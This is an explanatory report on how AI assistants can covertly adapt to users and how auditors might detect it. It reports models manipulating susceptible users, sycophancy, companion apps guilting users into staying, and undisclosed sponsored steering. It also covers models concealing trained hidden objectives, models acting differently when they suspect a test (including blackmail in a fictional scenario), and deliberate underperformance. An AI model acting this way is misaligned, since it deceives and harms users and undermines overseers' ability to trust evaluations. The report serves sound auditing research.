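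The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried mostly failed. Mixing standard safety examples into the training, up to 75 percent of the data, barely reduced the harmful behavior. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some situations, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged people from travelling, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often missed the harmful behavior. The model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored the same as before training, and adding safety examples even improved some scores without fixing the behavior.

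When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Training had apparently distorted both their reasoning and their answers.

This is good evidence that the incentive can produce targeting, but weak evidence about how often it does. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call their advice situation unrealistic. The models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing real evaluators that wrong answers were right. But a model usually has no information about a paid evaluator, so it has less opportunity to single out susceptible ones.

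A later paper, *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), found that manipulation rates varied widely between tasks and prompts, and that the most extreme rates required instructions that explicitly permitted manipulation, which deployed products don't typically have. It concludes that the behavior it measured poses no substantial harm in the near term.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it too agreeable. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

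OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The memory feature sometimes made the problem worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. In a small randomized test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

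The randomized test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same ratings that had helped cause the problem. If people like flattery, a more flattering model will do well in training and in the test. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioral problems even when the user data look good.

The episode supports Williams and colleagues' warning about user ratings, in a product with hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI reported a general shift toward agreeing with users and did not mention any sign that the model singled out susceptible ones. No public evidence shows that a commercial assistant has learned to do that from ratings.

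### Companion apps that don't want to say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) and other earlier research found that such chatbots can relieve loneliness. Most of the apps earn more from advertising, subscriptions or purchases when people stay longer.

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o write the user's side of 200 short conversations per app, each ending with a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people then checked the apps' replies for emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something.

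They found it in 59 percent of replies from PolyBuzz, 57 percent from Talkie, 31 percent from Replika, 26.5 percent from Character.ai and 13.5 percent from Chai. The five apps averaged 37.4 percent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none, so a companion app can evidently work without such replies.

In an experiment to measure the effect on people, 1,161 US adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The way the chatbot replied was assigned at random.

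| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea that it needed the user | 0.93 | 42 |

People stayed because they were curious or wanted to object, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. In a sample of 250 who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Because these users had already said what they wanted, their staying is clearer evidence of a system working against its users than extra time in a game or a feed would be.

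Participants in this experiment lost about a minute, and they were there for a paid study rather than for companionship. In another experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others.

The audit covered real products but used new accounts and only four exchanges before each farewell. It therefore shows how the apps responded to a goodbye, not whether they put more pressure on lonely users. It also can't show whether the companies wrote these tactics into the models' instructions or the models learned them in training.

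### What OpenAI promises about advertising

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for logged-in US adults on the Free and low-cost Go plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads don't influence the answers and that advertisers don't see users' conversations. Ads are labeled and appear separately from the answer. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI also says it checks whether a conversation is suitable for ads and helps keep them out of emotionally vulnerable or sensitive conversations.

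By 21 October 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on it, and its ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI can use conversations to choose ads without sharing them with advertisers. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what a user wants over several turns of a conversation, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers. Search Engine Land adds that OpenAI may personalize ads but does not share users' chats or histories with advertisers.

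OpenAI argues that ads help it offer more powerful features to people who don't pay. Users can avoid the ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day. In the economic model of *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), some people on a plan with ads do better than they would if the company offered only subscriptions, while people on ad-free plans do worse. The paper also cites a survey in which some users said advertising would make them less willing to use personalization. People who trust an assistant less with their circumstances will get less suitable advice from it, even if the ads never affect its answers.

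### When a sponsor gets into the answer

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what could happen if a company stopped separating ads from answers. They asked 23 language models to recommend a flight. The models' standing instructions encouraged them to favor certain airlines that paid a commission, but didn't require them to. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other one.

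Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. Although nobody had told the models to treat richer and poorer customers differently, on average they recommended the sponsored flight 64 percent of the time to customers whose messages suggested they were well off and 49 percent of the time to those who seemed poorer.

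In another test, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, but models often brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, so fact-checking the responses would not have revealed the problem.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on twelve models and found that users had a simple defence, which was to ask first for a neutral comparison table. Sponsored recommendations then fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent in ten open models and from 53 percent to zero in two from OpenAI. They also found three errors in their early attempts that had each shifted a result by tens of percentage points, so the exact rates in such simulations deserve some caution.

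*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book from a Kindle catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and which books it had favored. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no steering.

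| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| The chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The chatbot persuaded and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot's wording affected people's choices much more than the order of the books did. The labels had no statistically significant effect on those choices, which is evidence against rules that rely on disclosure alone.

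It is less clear that the participants lost anything. A lottery had picked the sponsored books, so they were no worse on average, and people who had faced persuasion were about as likely as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. When they learned of the persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points. People who used the chatbot were also more satisfied with the experience than those who searched. But a real sponsor might use the same persuasion to sell something worse or more expensive.

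A travel company's own randomized tests could miss harm to its customers. *TourMart* (2026) points out that a message that steers someone to an unsuitable trip with a high commission can raise bookings as much as one that finds them a better trip.

Advertisers could also influence an assistant without any written instruction, so someone who read only its instructions would not detect the sponsorship. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes identifying the parts of a model that affect how readily it recommends a brand, then selling advertisers the right to strengthen them. In its experiments, stronger changes made the brand more prominent in the answers. This is a research proposal, and its goals include user satisfaction.

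### Guessing what the user can afford

An assistant may favor expensive products even when nobody is paying it to. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as personal agents, assistants that can look things up and act for their user. They created 32 fictional users, half wealthy and half in financial trouble, and let the agents read the users' profiles or emails. Every user made equally neutral requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and the agents chose from the same 200 flights at fixed prices.

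Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for health insurance. Compared with agents without information about the user, agents with that information recommended flights that were on average $85 more expensive for wealthy people and $51 cheaper for poorer people.

Recommending different flights to rich and poor travellers may be good service. A rich traveller might prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and a poorer one will probably be glad of a cheap ticket. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether users would be worse off in these cases.

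The case against the agents is much stronger when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything other than price. When users stated a maximum price in dollars, the gap nearly closed for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

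Hiding the financial information removed most of the gap. But when Priyanshu and colleagues hid only the user's employment, GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew by 40 percent, perhaps because the model relied more on the remaining financial details. Agents could also infer wealth from ordinary emails, so withholding an income doesn't necessarily protect the user.

The users and flights were fictional, and the profiles were more clear-cut than most people's finances. The experiment also tested only single requests under neutral instructions, so it doesn't show how a commercial assistant with its own safeguards and a long memory would behave.

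### Agents that bargain

A seller's agent can set a personal price by haggling, without a stored profile or a pricing formula. If Maya writes that she needs a bicycle by Friday and hasn't found another, the agent can infer that she will probably pay more.

She could send an agent of her own, but it might give away the same information. In a market that Anthropic ran for its employees, one buyer's agent said in its opening post that it could spend up to $100 on a bike. The seller's agent asked about $75 for a broken folding bike, and they settled on $65.

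Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained for them without further human help. The company ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

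Opus, the more capable model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. Haiku sold the broken bike for $38, less than Opus got from the same buyer. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' initial asking prices.

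People represented by Haiku didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as Opus users did. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. If an assistant company gave some customers a weaker bargaining agent, those customers could lose money on every purchase without knowing it.

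The participants were volunteers from one company, bargaining with colleagues, and 46 percent said they would pay for the service. Other tests have used simulated markets. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had agents negotiate on behalf of consumers and sellers. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarizes the results as large differences in performance, with some agents overspending or agreeing to unreasonable deals.

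A good buyer's agent could also protect people from personalized prices. It could ask dozens of sellers for offers in the time a person takes to check two, which would make the sellers compete for the buyer. This works only if the agent doesn't reveal the most the buyer would pay and passes on the best offer, whatever it has inferred about the buyer's income.

Buyers may soon meet sellers' agents inside the assistants they already use. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, the company began testing Sponsored Agents in September 2026, which let someone who clicks an ad in ChatGPT chat with a business's sponsored agent. That person could then go from asking ChatGPT for neutral advice to telling a seller's agent their needs and budget without leaving the app.

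## Which methods can find hidden adaptation in AI assistants?

Maya can't tell from one answer whether an assistant would have shown Leo a cheaper laptop. Investigators can learn more, but how much depends on their access. Some can only use the assistant as customers do, while others can also read its logs or examine the model itself.

### Paired tests with invented users

With outside access, the basic method is the paired test that researchers have long used on hotel and shopping sites. An assistant makes it harder because its answer is free text that changes from one run to the next:

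1. Write two user profiles that differ in one respect, such as savings or debts, and load each into the assistant's memory.
2. Send the same request many times under each profile, in a new conversation each time.
3. Score every answer. Record the price of the top recommendation, whether the cheapest suitable product is missing, whether the stated prices are right and whether the answer discloses a sponsor.
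4. Run two identical copies of one profile as well. Any gap between the copies is noise.

Suppose that the price of the recommended laptop varies between runs with a standard deviation of $150. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of $50, an investigator needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 150² / 50² ≈ 141

runs per profile. A $20 gap would take about 880. If the profile with savings averages $640, the one with debts averages $560 and two copies of the latter differ by $8, the $80 gap is very unlikely to be noise.

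If an assistant treats one wealthy and one poorer profile differently, that doesn't show that it responds to wealth in general. It may have reacted to a specific detail, such as a ski trip that the investigator mentioned to make one user look rich. Priyanshu and colleagues, whose agents recommended flights to wealthy and poorer users, reduced this problem by combining five traits with two values each: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. That gives 2⁵ = 32 profiles, or 16 pairs that differ only in finances. They called all 32 people Alex so that names couldn't affect the result. If finances made no difference, the chance of the wealthier user getting the more expensive recommendation in all 16 pairs would be 1 in 65,536.

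Omissions are easy to miss unless the investigator knows what the assistant could have offered. Priyanshu and colleagues supplied the list of flights, priced from $91 to $883. So when a user asked for the most affordable flight and an agent recommended a $601 business-class ticket, the researchers knew it had passed over a $91 flight. To test a real shop, the investigator would have to record everything on sale when the assistant made its recommendation.

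The amount of personal information an agent sees also affects the result. When the agents could see only the subject lines of a user's emails, none of the 13 models showed a significant gap between rich and poor users. With two emails open, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights to wealthy users that were $248 more expensive than those it recommended to poor ones, but with the whole inbox the gap was $59. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the financial emails stand out more when the agent reads little else. An investigator who tested only one of these settings could misjudge the size of the effect by a factor of four.

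A record that an agent read a piece of information is also weak evidence that the agent used it. GPT-5-nano looked up the users' finances, yet the flights it recommended differed by only $13 in price.

Two technical errors can spoil such a test. Some Gemini models recommended options that didn't exist, so Priyanshu and colleagues dropped five of their 39 combinations of model and product. Otherwise, a cheap option that a model had made up would have counted as a low price. Investigators also need to shuffle the list of options, because *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shopping agents strongly favor whatever comes first.

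That study also puts a dollar value on marketing. If an agent picks an $840 laptop with a "best seller" badge as often as the same laptop at $800 without one, the badge is worth $40. If price has little effect on an agent's choices, every kind of marketing will get a large dollar value, so the figure is hard to compare between models.

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that in most such research, the researchers write the requests themselves and send them through a programming interface for developers (API) instead of the app that the public uses. The results describe the model, but they may miss the effects of any memory, instructions and ads that the app adds.

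### Replaying real conversations

A company with logs can test its assistant with real requests instead of invented users. It can change one stored fact about the person who made a request and see whether the answer changes.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT's answers change with the user's first name, which ChatGPT can remember. They took the opening messages of real chats and generated answers for different names, such as a female-sounding and a male-sounding one. A language model then compared the answers. The researchers replayed only the first message because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

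Since answers vary by chance, the researchers counted differences in each direction and subtracted one count from the other. Suppose a shop replays 1,000 requests, each with a wealthy and a poorer version of the user. In 30 pairs the wealthy version gets the more expensive laptop, and in 22 the poorer version does. The net difference is 8 pairs, or 0.8 percent of the 1,000. If both directions were equally likely, the 52 pairs that differ would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time, so this isn't good evidence of targeting.

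Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of answers between men's and women's names. Less than 0.1 percent of pairs reinforced a harmful gender stereotype, though the rate was higher in some tasks and exceeded 2 percent when the oldest model wrote stories. These results are reassuring about how those 2024 models respond to names, but a name tells an assistant much less about a user than a memory of the user's debts does.

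A newer OpenAI method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), tests answers later in a conversation by keeping everything up to a chosen user message and regenerating only the next answer. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. With recent data, their predictions were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, apparently because the replay didn't reproduce the real product's conditions closely enough.

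Instead of swapping one model for another, an investigator could keep the model and change the user's details. But earlier messages can still reveal the original details. If a user named Maya has already mentioned her second home, deleting "high income" from the assistant's memory won't make her look poor. The investigator would have to rewrite those messages too, which makes the conversation less realistic.

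Replay also needs a large sample to find rare problems. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million. Manipulation of 2 percent of users, as in the earlier experiment with simulated users, would appear many times, but an average over all users could still hide it.

Companies can also compare outcomes across groups of real users without replaying anything. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) compares a lender's profit from different groups of borrowers. If the lender charges one group more because its members are less likely to shop around, it should earn more from them. But a profit gap could also arise because some groups accept only the best offers. To check, the study used the lender's initial offers to estimate what the profits would have been if everyone had accepted.

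An auditor could compare the commission that an assistant's recommendations would earn from users with savings and from users with debts. The comparison should include recommendations that users turned down, because sales records leave out users who recognized bad advice and rejected it. Any remaining difference may arise because users with savings ask for better products. The company could test this by generating a second answer to a random sample of requests with the assistant's memory of the user switched off.

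### Looking for a hidden objective

In all these tests, the investigator has to choose which users to compare. If an assistant treats recently divorced people differently and nobody thinks to test for divorce, the tests will miss it. Investigators who have the model itself can try to find out what it has learned without guessing the right group first.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the system that rates answers during training, even by exploiting that system's mistakes, and to conceal this. Then, as a game, four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

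The three teams that had the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. The successful teams' methods included provoking revealing answers, examining the model's internal activity and searching the training data.

According to a research digest, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, critics of the experiment say that the tools for examining internal activity mostly helped the teams search the training data for incriminating passages. If so, the experiment supports giving auditors the training data more than it supports giving them the tools. It may also have been easier than a real case, because an assistant that has learned from thumbs-up ratings to flatter anxious people may have no incriminating document in its training data, only a faint pattern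 across millions of ratings.

Human teams are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it rarely admitted to. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right.

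| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, including setting the model's instructions | 35.5% |
| The same, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |
| The same, plus many samples of the user's side of a chat, written by the model | 53.2% |
| The same, plus many samples of free text, written by the model | 58.0% |

The honesty tool backfired because models often reported faults they didn't have, which led the agent to investigate the wrong things. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, its success rate averaged 51.3 percent on the easiest kind of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest.

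These rates somewhat overstate the agent's performance, since an auditor who reports ten suspicions and gets one right has made nine false accusations. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator might do better.

One of the 14 behaviors was hidden adaptation to the user. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. The tools for reading the model's internal activity didn't help.

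The successful method was to have the model write the user's messages. The model repeatedly wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent posed as people from different AI companies and noticed the favoritism. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The method is encouraging because it suggests which users to test. But the model had learned the behavior from material about those same users, and the method might work less well if the favored group were harder to name.

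### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These can contain inferences about the user that never appear in the answer.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate activations into English. They start with two copies of the model. One turns a list of activations, *h*, into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the list from that text alone. Training reduces the error

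‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt list. If the two lists are close, the text must have carried much of the information. The trained systems recover 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations, and their texts can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could have inferred it from the conversation.

The method helped explain a real case of unwanted adaptation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The translated activations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it answered. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in another language. Nobody had designed the model to guess people's native language, and a user could have seen the odd answer but not the guess behind it.

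The researchers also gave the tool to AI agents investigating the model from Marks and colleagues' game. According to the digest, some agents found the root of the problem without seeing the training data, while agents with older tools failed. This answers part of the criticism of the original game.

However, the translations sometimes contain made-up details, such as a king who isn't in the text, though the general theme is usually right. Even a correct translation that describes Maya as wealthy doesn't show that her wealth affected the advice, since the model may encode that information without using it.

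An investigator can test for an effect by altering the activations and checking whether the answer changes, in effect running a paired test inside the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a poem, editing the English text so that the planned rhyme was "mouse" instead of "rabbit". They then converted the edited text back into activations and let the model continue. The rhyme changed about half the time. An investigator could replace "wealthy" with "poor" in the same way and check which laptop the model recommends, although nobody seems to have tested this on shopping advice.

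*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers are turning such methods toward practical safety work. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. One reason for the shift is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. An auditor who reads only the answer and the written reasoning may therefore miss more in future.

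### When the model suspects a test

AI models often suspect that somebody is testing them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A company has to program an ordinary website to recognize an investigator, as Uber did with Greyball, but a capable model may detect a test without being programmed to.

To measure how recognizable tests are, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 its own transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. It classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

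AI models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The digest describes an experiment in which a Claude model had a fictional chance to blackmail someone and never did in 180 runs. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to suspecting a test, the model blackmailed the person in 13 of 180 runs. Gemini models, by contrast, sometimes behaved worse when they suspected a test, because they reasoned that simulated actions had no consequences.

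An invented shopper with a tidy profile and an unusually neutral request could also make the assistant suspect a test. If it then recommends the cheap laptop to every invented shopper, that is little evidence of how it treats real customers. Evidence from ordinary use, whether replayed logs or chats that users donate, avoids most of this problem, as the Uber drivers' trip records did.

Outsiders can use public data to make predictions that are less accurate but still useful. WildChat is a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. When Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats per model instead of recent private conversations, the average error of their predictions rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. However, WildChat's users were talking to much older models without today's shopping tools.

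### Testing the whole product

A model that treats Maya and Leo alike can be part of a product that doesn't. The shop that runs the assistant may tell it to favor certain brands, its search tool may return different pages for each user, and its advertising system may choose sponsors from their chats. An auditor can hold these parts constant one by one. In this invented example, Maya's recommended laptop costs more than Leo's:

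| What the auditor does | Gap |
|---|---|
| Tests the full product | $90 |
| Removes the shop's instructions | $40 |
| Also gives both users the same search results | $15 |
| Also clears the assistant's memory | $0 |

Here the model by itself accounts for little of the gap, so an audit of the model alone would have missed most of it. The share attributed to each component can depend on the order in which the components are removed. For example, an instruction to "suggest premium brands to suitable customers" has no effect once the memory is removed, because the assistant can no longer identify them.

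Most of these steps require access to the product's internal settings. An outsider can measure the $90 gap and perhaps clear the memory, but can't tell whether the instructions or the search results caused the rest of the gap.

The auditor also has to know which version was running. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a given kind of misbehavior often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Updates to the standing instructions may explain part of this. To make its assistant auditable, a company would therefore need to store the model version, instructions, memory, search results and ads behind each answer.

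### How much access should auditors have?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), the best-known case for more access, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who see only a system's outputs can't study its parts separately, may draw misleading conclusions and struggle to explain the failures they find. Access to the weights allows stronger tests, while documents and training data show auditors where to look.

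Later experiments support much of this. In Marks and colleagues' game, the one team with only outside access failed. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which outside access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

But the most successful tools in AuditBench used only text, which complicates its own case for examining a model's internal activity. Those tools still needed more control than a chat app gives, because the investigator had to make the model write the user's messages or continue raw text. For detecting hidden adaptation, the most valuable inside access may be to the logs and standing instructions, along with the ability to rerun a request with one fact changed.

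Developers have serious reasons to limit access. For logs, the strongest is privacy, because removing a name doesn't always hide who wrote a message. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't directly reproduce their results because the chats are private. OpenAI's replay study used only chats from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it published only totals.

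Security is a better argument against giving auditors a model's weights than against letting them use the weights under supervision. A company can't recall a stolen copy, but auditors don't need a copy if they work on the company's own computers. Developers also want to keep their training methods from competitors. Confidentiality agreements can cover that, though they may also stop an auditor from publishing an embarrassing result.

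In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave partial access to METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, letting it test their most capable internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR was studying whether AI agents could escape human control, not how assistants treat customers. According to the digest, the companies could redact the report or withdraw without public notice, and nobody verified what they said about themselves. An audit on those terms can uncover problems, but a company could withdraw before the public learned of them.

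AI companies can also take smaller steps to help outside researchers. Eloundou and colleagues published how OpenAI's models receive a user's custom instructions so that other researchers can test any profile. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page offers a dataset for independent research on how people use Claude.

An auditor could also test private conversations without reading them. The auditor would choose which user details to swap and how to score the answers, and the company would run the test on its logs and return only the totals. The auditor would still have to check that the company used the real logs and the model its customers get. A cryptographic proof could establish part of this but would take a lot of computation for a large model, so for now a supervised visit to the company's servers is more practical.
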